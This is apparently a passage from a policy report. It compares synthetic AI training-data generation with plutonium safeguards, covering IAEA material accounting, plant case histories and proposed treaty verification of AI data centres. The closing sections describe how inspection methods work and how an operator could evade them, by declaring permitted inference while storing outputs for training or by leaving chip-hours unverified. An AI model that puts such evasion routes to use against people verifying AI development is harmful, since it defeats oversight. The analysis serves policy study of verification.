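An ordinary service produces far more text than any of these corpora contain. Pichai said Google's products processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, seven times the figure a year earlier. At that rate, Google's systems process the roughly 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models in about eight hours, and the 17 trillion used to train Trinity Large in less than four.

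A newer figure covers only the interfaces that software developers use to access Google's models. These processed 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026, up from 19 billion in May, according to ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026), a report in Kannada. At the October rate, processing 36 trillion tokens takes about 19 hours.

Only some of these tokens would be useful for training. The count includes the documents and questions that the models read as well as the text they write. A service may also feed the whole conversation back into the model with each new message, which counts the same text many times. The Decoder, a technology news site, called an earlier Google total mostly a measure of computing effort. Reasoning models increase the count further because they write out long reasoning before each answer. Gemini Flash 2.5 used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor,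 according to The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total*.

The reasoning a model writes out before its answer can be useful training data. When PleIAs retrained its main model without the reasoning passages in SYNTH, the model's score on open-ended questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, and its score on a test of nuclear knowledge fell by about ten points. Its multiple-choice score barely changed.

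Much of the rest would be repetitive, trivial or wrong, and poor text harms training as well as taking up space. *It's All Training* cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) in which a model trained on seven parts junk to one part useful text could store only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it could without the junk.

Google has not published what share of its tokens is usable. If it were one in a thousand, Google would still collect 3.2 trillion usable tokens a month, enough to match phi-4's synthetic data in four days and Qwen3's whole corpus in about eleven months. Volume is therefore unlikely to be the constraint for a provider of this size. The difficulty is finding the usable tokens, and even those may not teach a model anything new.

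### Why selection matters

A model learns nothing, on average, from a random sample of its own output. Training on a text makes that text more likely. If the model produces texts in proportion to the probabilities it already gives them, the adjustments cancel out. Write p(x) for the probability of a text x, and ∇ for the rate of change as the parameters change. Training pushes the parameters in the direction ∇ log p(x), whose average over the model's own output is

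Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

If the developer trains only on texts that pass a check, the average gradient becomes ∇ log P, where P is the model's overall probability of passing. Each training step then makes the model more likely to pass. The improvement comes from the checker, which adds information that the raw output lacked.

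Other additions can serve the same purpose. A different model's output contains that model's knowledge, a customer's reaction contains a judgement, and a rephrased article contains the facts in the original. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters each improved after training on rephrased text from a generator of their own size. The test used a small set of 1.3 million tokens and measured how well the models answered questions. The gains were larger when the model being trained was stronger, but beyond a certain point a stronger generator did not increase them.

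### How little selected data can change a model

A small amount of well-chosen data can noticeably change a capable model. Erben and colleagues describe how the Allen Institute for AI refined Tülu 405B, a very large model, using pairs of better and worse answers. This step used about 150 million tokens and 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

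The gains can be larger on a narrow skill. Liu and colleagues (2023), whom Erben and colleagues also cite, used high-quality synthetic data to raise a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%. The extra training took about 2% as much computation as the original training. Earlier models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on the same problems. Erben and colleagues caution that small models trained this way seem to lack the flexible reasoning of large ones across subjects.

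PleIAs found a similar limit in its experiments. It trained two comparison models on ordinary text, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents, and neither could give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. Both learned the format from about 140,000 extra examples, which took 0.2% of the original computation, but they still scored no better than chance on a broad test of academic knowledge. The SYNTH model, which has the same architecture, scored 16 to 17 points higher than they did on multiple-choice tests. In these cases, models learned a format, a preference or a single skill from small datasets, but needed a corpus of many billions of tokens to improve broadly.

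### Whether a student can exceed its teacher

If a student could only imitate its teacher, stored outputs would spread existing abilities without extending them. A training limit would then have less to fear from them. Phi-4 is a counterexample on some tests. Abdin and colleagues name GPT-4o as its teacher and report these scores, in per cent:

| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
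| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| Broad academic knowledge (MMLU) | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

To make sure phi-4 had not seen the problems before, the team also tested it on American mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after they had finished collecting data. It did better on these than much larger models.

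The usual explanation is that checking removes much of the teacher's bad work, so the student learns from examples that are more reliable than the teacher's usual output. The table partly supports this. Phi-4 gained in mathematics and science, where answers are easy to check, and fell far behind on isolated facts, which selection can't supply if the teacher doesn't produce them. But programs are also easy to check, and GPT-4o kept its lead in programming. Phi-4 also learned from tens of millions of problems and solutions that the team collected from public websites and other sources, so GPT-4o was not its only teacher.

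AlphaGo Zero is a stronger demonstration because it had no human games to learn from. The rules of Go determine who has won, so every result could be checked perfectly, and the program could keep improving long after it had passed every human player. Few tasks outside games, mathematics and programming have a check that is as reliable and easy to run. Where the only judge is another model, the model being trained may just learn to produce answers that the judge rates highly.

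### Model collapse

Selection and fresh sources matter even more when models train on model output over many generations. In 2023 and 2024, groups led by Shumailov, Dohmatob and Alemohammad described model collapse, a decline in which outputs become less varied and lose rare material.

By the calculation above, training on a model's own output changes nothing on average. The problem arises because any actual sample differs from the average by chance. If a model discusses some obscure subject in one document in 10,000 on average, and writes 10,000 documents to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the subject. The successor then has no examples to learn it from, and later generations cannot recover it. Such losses build up, and mistakes can too.

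The main reply is that developers do not train this way. They keep human text in the mixture, base new synthetic text on it, and filter the results. *It's All Training* argues that fixed source articles and varied tasks guard against collapse "by construction", citing 2024 work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues. Several successful models of 2026 learned from large amounts of synthetic text, which partly supports this reply. But the models that generated that text were only a few steps removed from human writing, so these successes provide little evidence about a long chain of models with no outside source.

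Variety can also decrease within a single generation. The PleIAs team found that one large model kept using a narrow range of phrasings even when its instructions changed, so they randomised the settings for each question. They add that Microsoft's earlier phi-1.5, trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, had a similar weakness, and that Microsoft brought back selected web pages for later phi models. The PleIAs models still do badly on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

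### Grades of data and grades of plutonium

Model collapse resembles the way plutonium loses quality as fuel stays in a reactor, but text is much easier to restore. A developer can go back to the human originals or run a better checker, whereas the plant the United States considered for upgrading reactor-grade plutonium would have cost billions of dollars. For a set of mathematics problems, a comparable upgrade takes only a short program that checks the answers.

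For this reason, the low average quality of text from an ordinary service offers even less protection than the low grade of plutonium from a power reactor. Generating text deliberately gives better material from the start, much as a short stay in the reactor does. SYNTH's hundred questions per passage, none of them asked by a customer, are a reasonable counterpart to discharging fuel after a few months.

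The grade of data also depends on which model is trained on it, whereas plutonium that is 94% plutonium-239 is weapons-grade no matter who has it. GPT-4o's best answers helped to train phi-4, but training GPT-4o on its own unselected answers would not have improved it on average. No fixed number of tokens could therefore serve as a threshold like the IAEA's 8 kg for plutonium.

For the same reason, stored text normally loses value with time. A leading model of 2026 would probably learn very little from answers that GPT-4o wrote in 2024. A training limit could slow that loss by keeping new models from overtaking old ones. Text from the best existing models would then stay useful for longer, and a company that had stored it would have more reason to keep it.

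## How inspectors account for plutonium in spent fuel and at reprocessing plants

The IAEA's figure of 8 kg is useful only where inspectors can tell whether that much plutonium is missing. At a power reactor, they can tell by counting the fuel assemblies that contain the plutonium, and they hardly measure the plutonium itself. A reprocessing plant cuts up and dissolves the assemblies, so the accounts then depend on measurements, which are never exact.

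### Counting fuel at the reactor

Each fuel assembly carries a serial number. The operator records when the assembly arrives, where it sits in the core, when it moves to the cooling pond and when it leaves the site. Inspectors compare these records with the fuel itself. This method, which safeguards specialists call item accounting, has no margin of error because an assembly is either in its place or not.

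The operator also reports how much plutonium the fuel contains, a figure it calculates rather than measures. A computer program uses the composition of the fresh fuel and the assembly's burnup to calculate how much plutonium has formed and how much has split. The result can be wrong by several per cent. For a year's discharge containing 200 kg of plutonium, a 5% error is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The error does little harm while the fuel stays in one piece, because a wrong estimate doesn't help anyone take plutonium out of an assembly. Inspectors need the figure mainly to judge how many missing assemblies would add up to a significant quantity, which is two for typical fuel.

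Counting cannot show that fuel assemblies are genuine, so inspectors also check that the fuel gives off the radiation it should. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists several ways a state might hide a diversion, including replacing real assemblies with dummies, borrowing material from another plant while inspectors visit, falsifying records and tampering with cameras.

The quickest check uses Cherenkov light. Gamma rays from the fission products knock electrons loose in the surrounding water, and some of those electrons travel faster than light does in water, producing a faint blue and ultraviolet glow. An inspector stands on a bridge over the pond and points a viewing device straight down at each assembly. Real fuel glows in the narrow gaps between its rods, in a pattern that a steel dummy does not reproduce. The glow weakens as fuel ages and is also weak in low-burnup fuel, which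 contains the plutonium best suited to weapons.

Gamma and neutron detectors take longer to use but can give inspectors more information. The most detailed instrument, a gamma tomograph, surrounds the assembly with detectors and produces an image of its cross-section that can reveal a missing rod. That matters because a state might remove some rods and leave the rest of the assembly in place. An assembly of a common design has 264 rods, each with about 18 g of plutonium, so a state would have to remove about 450 rods to collect 8 kg.

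Measuring every assembly would take a long time. Suppose a pond holds 1,000 assemblies and two are dummies. If an inspector tests a randomly chosen fraction f of them, the chance of missing both dummies is about (1 − f)². The inspector would have to test about 290 assemblies for a 50% chance of finding at least one dummy, and about 680 for a 90% chance.

To avoid repeating this work at every visit, inspectors use seals and cameras, which they call containment and surveillance. Cameras above the pond take pictures at short intervals. Moving spent fuel off the site takes hours and requires a crane and a heavy shielded flask, so it is hard to do between two pictures. Seals on the closed reactor and on storage casks show whether anyone has opened them. As long as this record has no gaps, inspectors can treat their last count as valid. If a camera fails, they may have to measure the fuel again,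 which is difficult when it is inside a closed cask.

Reactors that refuel while running need closer watching. CANDU fuel comes in small bundles, and roughly a hundred spent bundles contain a significant quantity of plutonium. The IAEA installs radiation detectors that count the bundles as they leave the core.

Inspectors also need to know how the reactor is being used, because item accounting covers only the fuel that the operator has declared. The glossary gives the example of a state that puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates it and removes it. Item accounting would not reveal this, because every declared assembly would still be there.

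### How soon inspectors should notice a loss

Safeguards agreements under the NPT set the objective of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in a 1980 IAEA Bulletin article. The IAEA takes a significant quantity of plutonium to be 8 kg. It bases "timely" on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal parts for a weapon.

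The glossary's estimates of conversion time are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested the rest of the device, and they exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that, on these assumptions, the time available for detection should roughly equal the conversion time.

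The table sets the glossary's conversion times beside the IAEA's detection goals, which appear in the IAEA's 2001 edition of the glossary.

| Form of the plutonium | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Oxide, nitrate or an unirradiated mixture with uranium | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |

The goal for irradiated fuel matches the upper end of its conversion time. The goal for separated plutonium is one month, which is longer than the slowest conversion in the first two rows. A well-prepared state could therefore remove plutonium oxide just after an inspection and finish the metal parts before the next. This mismatch may matter less than it appears from the table, because few states could have everything else ready without attracting attention. But it leaves inspectors very little time once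 plutonium has been separated from the spent fuel. Mixing the plutonium with uranium delays conversion by at most a couple of weeks. According to the glossary, pure compounds tend towards the lower end of the one-to-three-week range and mixtures towards the higher end.

The IAEA's inspection goal for a plant is therefore that inspectors should be able to conclude that nobody removed 8 kg of plutonium, either in a single action (abrupt diversion) or in small amounts over the accounting period, usually about a year (protracted diversion). Item counts and cameras can meet both parts of this goal at a reactor. At a reprocessing plant, protracted diversion is harder to detect than abrupt diversion.

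The IAEA wrote its standard inspection criteria between 1988 and 1995 on the assumption that any state might have the means to convert diverted material. It now adapts its inspections to each state and may accept longer detection times where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

### From assemblies to liquid

Spent fuel arrives at a reprocessing plant as assemblies, which inspectors count as they go into another pond. A machine then shears the rods into short pieces, which drop into hot nitric acid. The acid dissolves the fuel and leaves the metal tubes, known as hulls, with a little plutonium still stuck to them. Once the fuel has dissolved, inspectors can no longer count it as separate items.

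The solution flows into an accountability tank, where the plant makes the first real measurement of the plutonium. Operators measure the volume of the liquid, a laboratory measures the concentration of plutonium in a sample, and multiplying the two gives the amount. This amount usually differs from the reactor operator's calculation, and accountants call the gap the shipper/receiver difference. The glossary lists this difference as a place where a state could hide a diversion, because everybody expects the two figures to disagree.

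Next, an organic solvent draws the plutonium and uranium away from the waste, and further chemical steps separate the two. The plutonium comes out as a nitrate solution, which another unit turns into oxide powder and packs into cans. Inspectors can count, weigh and seal the cans. Between the tank and the cans, plutonium is spread through vessels, pipes, filters and sludge behind thick concrete.

Once in each accounting period, the operator compares the books with a physical inventory. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* covers the terms of this comparison, including book inventory, material balance and material unaccounted for (MUF). The formula is

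MUF = (B + R − S) − E,

where B is the amount measured at the beginning of the period, R the amount received, S the amount shipped out or discarded as waste, and E the amount measured at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and sends out 7,950 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If the operator finds 530 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg. Someone may have stolen 20 kg. Alternatively, the accountability tank may read slightly high, the waste may have contained more plutonium than the laboratory estimated, or some plutonium may have stuck to the inside of the equipment.

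MUF can also be negative, when the operator finds more plutonium than the books show. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which ran the Sellafield reprocessing site in England, said in a statement reported by the news site edie that some years showed gains and others losses. It compared this with gold refining, where the amount recovered never exactly matches the estimate for the ore. The comparison is fair as a description of measurement, but it can't settle whether any particular loss was innocent, because a theft smaller than the normal variation would produce similar figures.

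### The sums for an 800-tonne plant

The amount of plutonium a thief could take without inspectors noticing depends on the size of the plant. A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which 1% is plutonium, handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, or 1,000 significant quantities. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives the expected uncertainty of a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant as 1%, or a standard deviation of 80 kg for this plant.

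If nothing is missing, the MUF will vary around zero with a standard deviation σ of 80 kg. Inspectors have to choose a level at which to raise an alarm. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, statistical tables put that level at 1.645σ, or about 132 kg. If L kilograms are really missing, the MUF varies around L instead of zero, and the chance of an alarm is

Φ(L/σ − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. To make this chance 95%, L has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645σ. The smallest loss that inspectors would detect with that reliability is therefore 3.29σ, which is 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities.

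| Plutonium missing over a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

The yearly balance is close to useless for detecting the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb, which is the loss the IAEA most wants to detect, because an alarm is almost as likely when nobody has taken anything as when someone has taken that much.

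The 80 kg figure depends on how the measurement errors combine. Suppose the plant measures its 8 tonnes in 400 batches of 20 kg. If each measurement had an independent error of 1%, or 0.2 kg, most of the errors would cancel, and the total for the year would be uncertain by only 0.2 × √400 = 4 kg. Inspectors could then reliably detect a loss of about 13 kg. But if every measurement is 1% too high because someone calibrated the tank wrongly, the errors add up to 80 kg. A real plant has both kinds of error, but the shared ones dominate over a year, and taking more samples does not reduce them.

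Better instruments would reduce the smallest detectable loss, but not to 8 kg. Detecting a loss that small with 95% reliability would require a balance with a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the year's plutonium, but even good laboratory measurements of dissolved fuel have errors of a few tenths of a per cent. With an overall uncertainty of 0.3%, the smallest detectable loss would be 79 kg, still about ten significant quantities.

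Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plants that handle plutonium in bulk. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisited his argument some fifteen years later. Miller thought it reasonable to hold safeguards to these goals, partly to keep the international system credible. He also wanted national accounting to be strict enough to deter theft by insiders.

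A reasonable reply is that inspectors never rely on the material balance alone, and that a state would take a large risk even if its chance of being caught were well below 95%. The glossary makes a similar point about deterrence, which it calls essentially impossible to quantify. But this reply depends on the cameras, sensors and inspectors on site, rather than the accounts, to show that no plutonium has been diverted.

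### Faster balances, tank sensors and resident inspectors

A full inventory traditionally requires stopping the plant and washing the plutonium out of the equipment, so operators do it about once a year. With near-real-time accounting, they also calculate a plutonium balance every few weeks or more often while the plant keeps running. They measure what they can in the tanks and estimate the rest.

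Each balance then covers much less plutonium. The 800-tonne plant handles about 667 kg a month, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. If the same rule applied to each month, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 22 kg within a month. But they need a higher alarm threshold, because twelve tests a year with a 5% false-alarm rate would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance at 5% for the whole year raises the smallest monthly loss they can reliably detect to about 28 kg, or 3.6 significant quantities. Errors in estimating the plutonium inside the process raise it further.

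That is a big improvement against a sudden theft, but it helps much less against a slow one. A state that took 8 kg in equal amounts over twelve months would remove only 0.67 kg a month, a tenth of one standard deviation. Statistical tests for a trend across many balances help if the errors in different months are independent, in which case the uncertainty for the year falls to about 23 kg and the detectable loss to 76 kg. If the same faulty calibration affects every month, the yearly uncertainty is back to 80 kg.

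Process monitoring instead uses sensors that continuously record the level, density and temperature of the liquid in the tanks, and software that compares what leaves one tank with what arrives in the next. If someone removed 8 kg of plutonium at once from a tank holding 20 kg, the sensors should register the 40% loss within hours. Removing a few grams from each of a thousand batches would be much harder to distinguish from evaporation, sampling and instrument drift. The operator often owns the sensors, so inspectors also need a way to verify that the readings are authentic.

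At large plants in states without nuclear weapons, the IAEA can also keep inspectors on site whenever the plant is operating. They watch transfers, take their own samples and investigate odd readings while the material is still there. They can also check the plant against its design. States must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear plant, so inspectors can look for undeclared pipes before concrete and radiation block access to parts of the building.

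Together these measures make it difficult to take plutonium by any simple physical route. They don't reduce the systematic error in the yearly balance, so inspectors at a large plant can't use the accounts to rule out that 8 kg is missing. The measures also can't stop a state from expelling the inspectors and openly seizing its stock. If that stock is oxide powder, the conversion times imply that other governments would have one to three weeks to respond before the state had metal parts for a weapon.

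### Tokai, THORP and Rokkasho

Japan's Tokai plant, which began operating in 1977, was small by commercial standards. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that, over 25 years, the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than it should have. This shortfall was more than 25 significant quantities, and about 3% of the plutonium that had gone in.

Three months later, the government reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to hulls and 29 kg to the decay of plutonium-241 into americium. The decay is straightforward physics, but the waste figure is harder to accept without checking, because the glossary lists overstated discards as another way to conceal a diversion. The IAEA did not find that Japan had diverted any plutonium, and nothing in the public record suggests that it had. Even so, 59 kg, more than seven significant quantities,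 remained unexplained in one of the countries the IAEA inspected most closely.

Plutonium can also build up inside equipment. At a separate plant in Tokai that made plutonium fuel, about 70 kg had collected inside the enclosed workstations by 1994. The operator recovered most of it over the next few years for about $100 million. In the meantime, inspectors had rough measurements of the plutonium but could not weigh it.

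THORP, at Sellafield, lost a large amount of plutonium through a leak rather than theft. A pipe feeding one of the accountability tanks began to leak in about July 2004 and broke completely around January 2005. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel ran onto the floor of a sealed steel-lined cell. The liquid contained about 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. Staff missed warnings from instruments and samples. In April 2005, after the plant's accountants reported a discrepancy, staff sent a camera into the cell and found the liquid. The operator later pumped all of it back.

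The accounts did lead staff to a loss that the plant's operators had overlooked, but only about nine months after the leak began, three times the IAEA's goal for detecting a loss of irradiated plutonium. The IAEA's goals did not apply to THORP as they would in Japan, because Britain has nuclear weapons. European inspectors had the main responsibility. A plant can have good sensors and still lose track of 160 kg if nobody acts on the readings. In the 800-tonne example, the yearly balance alone would have missed a loss of that size about a third of the time.

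The IAEA and Japan had more time to prepare for Rokkasho, in northern Japan, than for any other large reprocessing plant. The IAEA installed its own measuring equipment during construction, checked the pipework against the design and set up an on-site laboratory with Japanese inspectors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's maximum capacity is 800 tonnes a year, the same as in the worked example.

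Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant has never run commercially. According to *Rokkasho redux* (Suzuki, 2023), construction began in 1993 and was first due to finish in 1997. Tests with real spent fuel between 2006 and 2008 revealed technical problems. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel, has since had to meet stricter safety rules introduced after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In August 2024 it announced the 27th delay and a new target of March 2027 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027*, 2024).

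By autumn 2026, that target looked doubtful. The governor of Aomori prefecture, where the plant stands, had already said that completion "will definitely be delayed", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The power company Kansai Electric was more optimistic in June. It reported that the main technical explanations to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority were finished, that preparing the amended application would take another three or four months, and that the target had not changed. On 7 September the regulator told the operator to continue preparing that application and asked for more work on the plans for inspecting the equipment.

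The plant will not start separating plutonium as soon as it is completed. The campaign group Friends of the Earth Japan points out in a questionnaire that the operator's documents distinguish completion, when the plant receives its final safety confirmation, from the start of operation, when it first shears new spent fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports that the operator expects to separate the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium from 70 tonnes of fuel between October 2027 and March 2028. The operator plans to process 400 tonnes of fuel and separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium in the year starting April 2030.

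Those figures imply a plutonium content of 0.8% to 0.9%, a little below the 1% in the worked example. At 0.8%, full capacity would yield 6.4 tonnes of plutonium a year. With an uncertainty of 1%, the reliably detectable loss would be about 210 kg, or 26 significant quantities. At the throughput planned for 2030, the detectable loss would be half that. The plant has the most elaborate safeguards system of any reprocessing plant, but nobody yet knows how large its MUF will be over years of full operation.

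In the meantime, Rokkasho remains mostly a fuel store. In October 2025 it held 2,968 tonnes of spent fuel, according to The Nation Thailand's *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* (2025). At 0.8% of the fuel's weight, the plutonium in it comes to nearly 24 tonnes, or about 3,000 significant quantities. Inspectors can count every fuel assembly until the plant starts shearing them.

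### Reactors with liquid fuel

Some reactor designs have no fuel assemblies to count. In a molten-salt reactor, the uranium or other fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid salt, which circulates through the core and then through a heat exchanger. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small one from 1965 to 1969. China started an experimental one in the Gobi Desert in 2023, and several companies are developing commercial designs.

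An inspector at such a reactor faces the problems of a reprocessing plant from the first day. Plutonium forms throughout the salt and flows with it, and some of it may stick to pipes or collect in filters. Sampling means drawing intensely radioactive liquid from a circuit at about 600 or 700°C, and the result is useful only if the salt is well mixed and the operator knows its total volume.

The MUF formula also needs two extra terms, because the amount of plutonium changes while the reactor runs:

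MUF = (B + R + P − F − S) − E,

where P is the plutonium that forms during the period and F is the plutonium that splits or changes into something else. Nobody can measure P or F directly. The operator has to calculate them from the reactor's power and the composition of the salt, as in a solid-fuel reactor. There, an error in the calculation does little harm because the assemblies are still in place. In a liquid-fuel reactor, the error goes straight into the MUF.

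If the salt contains 1,000 kg of plutonium and the operator can measure the total to within 1%, the inventories at the beginning and end of the period each have an uncertainty of 10 kg. If the errors are independent, the difference between the inventories is uncertain by about 14 kg, and the smallest reliably detectable loss is 47 kg, or nearly six significant quantities. This figure excludes the uncertainty in P and F, and it applies even before the operator has separated any plutonium. A shared calibration error would partly cancel here because it affects both inventories in the same direction, but it would not cancel when measuring a flow of salt out of the reactor.

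Designs differ widely in how much chemical processing happens on site. Some keep the salt in a sealed vessel for years and then replace the whole unit. Inspectors could treat the sealed unit almost as a single large item, with seals on the openings and sensors on the few pipes leading out. They would still have to monitor any fuel the operator added and account for the salt when someone opened the vessel.

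Other designs clean the salt continuously. A small reprocessing plant attached to the reactor removes fission products that absorb neutrons and returns the fuel to the core, so the reactor runs more efficiently. This is closer to the continuous loop of reinforcement learning than to an ordinary reactor, whose spent fuel waits in a pond. Inspectors cannot treat the start of reprocessing as a warning, because separation is part of normal operation.

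Thorium fuel turns into protactinium-233, which decays into uranium-233 with a half-life of 27 days. Some designs remove the protactinium from the salt so that it can decay without absorbing more neutrons. This produces nearly pure uranium-233, for which the IAEA's significant quantity is also 8 kg. Inspectors would also have to track the protactinium before it decays, although their accounts don't normally cover it.

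Inspectors could verify what the chemical equipment can do as well as what passes through it. A precedent is flow-sheet verification, which the IAEA introduced in the late 1990s to check that states were not separating worrying amounts of neptunium and americium. For a molten-salt reactor, inspectors could check the design and operating conditions to confirm that the cleaning system removes fission products but leaves the plutonium, uranium and protactinium in the salt. This would work best if separating the fissile material required different equipment. If changing the temperature or voltage were enough, inspectors would need continuous readings from the equipment.

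## What inspectors could observe of data generation in a data centre

No state has yet inspected another's AI data centres under a treaty, and the methods researchers propose for doing so are largely untested. Most are meant to catch hidden training runs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain how inspectors might confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. They focus on pre-training but add that future agreements might also have to cover inference.

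An operator that generates training data by permitted inference can declare all of the computation and withhold only its plans for the text. Most of the proposed checks are therefore less useful here than against a prohibited training run, which the operator has to conceal.

### Slow links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on bandwidth, the rate at which data can move, especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything outside the group. The slow connection can carry text but not gradients, the long lists of corrections that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together.

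Suppose the group generates 100,000 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion parameters. At about 4 bytes a token, it sends out text at 0.4 megabytes a second. A gradient for the same model contains 100 billion numbers, or 200 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. Sending it at that rate would take nearly six days, whereas ordinary training exchanges gradients every few seconds. Even if engineers reduced the traffic a thousandfold, each exchange would take about eight minutes. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless list advances in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification.

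A bandwidth limit does not prevent training inside the group of chips. Sixteen chips would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ treaty limit, according to its drafters' estimate, which implies about three months for 128 chips.

The limit barely hinders data generation, because it is designed to let text out. At 100,000 tokens a second, one group could send out a trillion tokens in under four months, and eight groups could do it in about two weeks. A meter on the connection would count the same number of bytes whether they went to customers or into a training set.

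Reinforcement learning spread across several groups would be affected more. After each update, the group that trains the model has to send another 200 gigabytes of new parameters to the groups that generate rollouts. A limit on incoming data would therefore slow the training, but a fixed model could keep generating a corpus indefinitely.

Unusually low outgoing traffic from a group of busy chips might mean that the operator is storing text inside the group or training there. It could also mean that the operator is running a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens for every short answer.

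### Classifying workloads from outside

Inspectors could also try to infer what chips are doing from their power use and the pattern of traffic between them. Training tends to repeat a regular cycle in which the chips process a batch, calculate corrections, exchange them and update the parameters. Inference for customers follows demand, which falls at night.

Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state wants to disguise its work. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could therefore record correctly labelled examples in the same data centre.

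A good classifier might detect some deliberate data generation. Nobody is waiting for the answers in a corpus such as SYNTH, so the operator can generate them in large batches at a steady rate, day and night. But companies also buy bulk processing to sort documents or summarise archives, and that work would probably look the same. Steady generation at full load would give inspectors a reason to ask questions, much as early discharge of reactor fuel does.

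### Re-running a sample of declared inference

Inspectors could run a stronger check using the operator's own log of the model, prompt, settings and output for each request. They pick records at random, repeat the computation on a cluster that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

Rerunning a model may not exactly reproduce an honest record of its output. Chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on what else they are processing, so rounding errors vary and the model occasionally selects a different token, after which the two texts can diverge completely. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this variation. Inspectors could also feed the recorded answer back through the model and check that each token has a plausible probability, without generating the answer again.

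Baker and colleagues consider two parts of the method unsolved. Researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool partial re-runs. They also need better estimates of how much power a workload should draw, so that sensors can show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.

Scher and Thiergart call the second task compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 95% of them, 360,000 remain unverified. That is enough for a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the treaty drafters' estimate of chip speed, and the draft would ban a run of that size. It is also enough to generate about a trillion tokens at the rate assumed above.

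Explaining the last 5% of hours therefore matters a great deal for training. But an operator that wants training data doesn't need those hours, because it can generate the text in the other 95%.

### Proof of inference and the purpose of the outputs

If every check succeeds, the inspectors know which model ran, what it received and what it produced, and that its parameters never changed. They still don't know whether the operator sent the output to a customer, deleted it or saved it for training, because the computation is identical in each case. The operator can also do more than one of these with the same output.

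When an operator runs inference, it may not yet have decided whether to train on the data it generates. A company that stores conversations in 2026 to investigate complaints can train on them in 2028, and no measurement made during the inference could have revealed that.

Reading the sampled prompts would help a little. If 600 out of 1,000 were competition mathematics problems, an inspector would reasonably ask why. A tutoring service might truthfully answer that its users need worked solutions, but a company building a corpus might falsely give the same answer. Reading prompts also exposes customers' private business to foreign inspectors, which is one reason Baker and colleagues emphasise confidential methods so strongly.

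Staff may provide better evidence of purpose than sensors, because someone has to choose the questions for a corpus, write the programs that check the answers and plan the later training run. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

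### A trillion tokens on one drive

Inspectors could also look for the stored text. A trillion tokens at about 4 bytes each take up 4 terabytes. A single hard drive can now hold over 30 terabytes and weighs less than a kilogram.

| Text | Tokens | Size at 4 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 80 billion | 0.32 terabytes |
| phi-4's synthetic data | 400 billion | 1.6 terabytes |
| Worked example | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes |
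| Trinity Large's synthetic data | 8 trillion | 32 terabytes |
| Qwen3's training data | 36 trillion | 144 terabytes |
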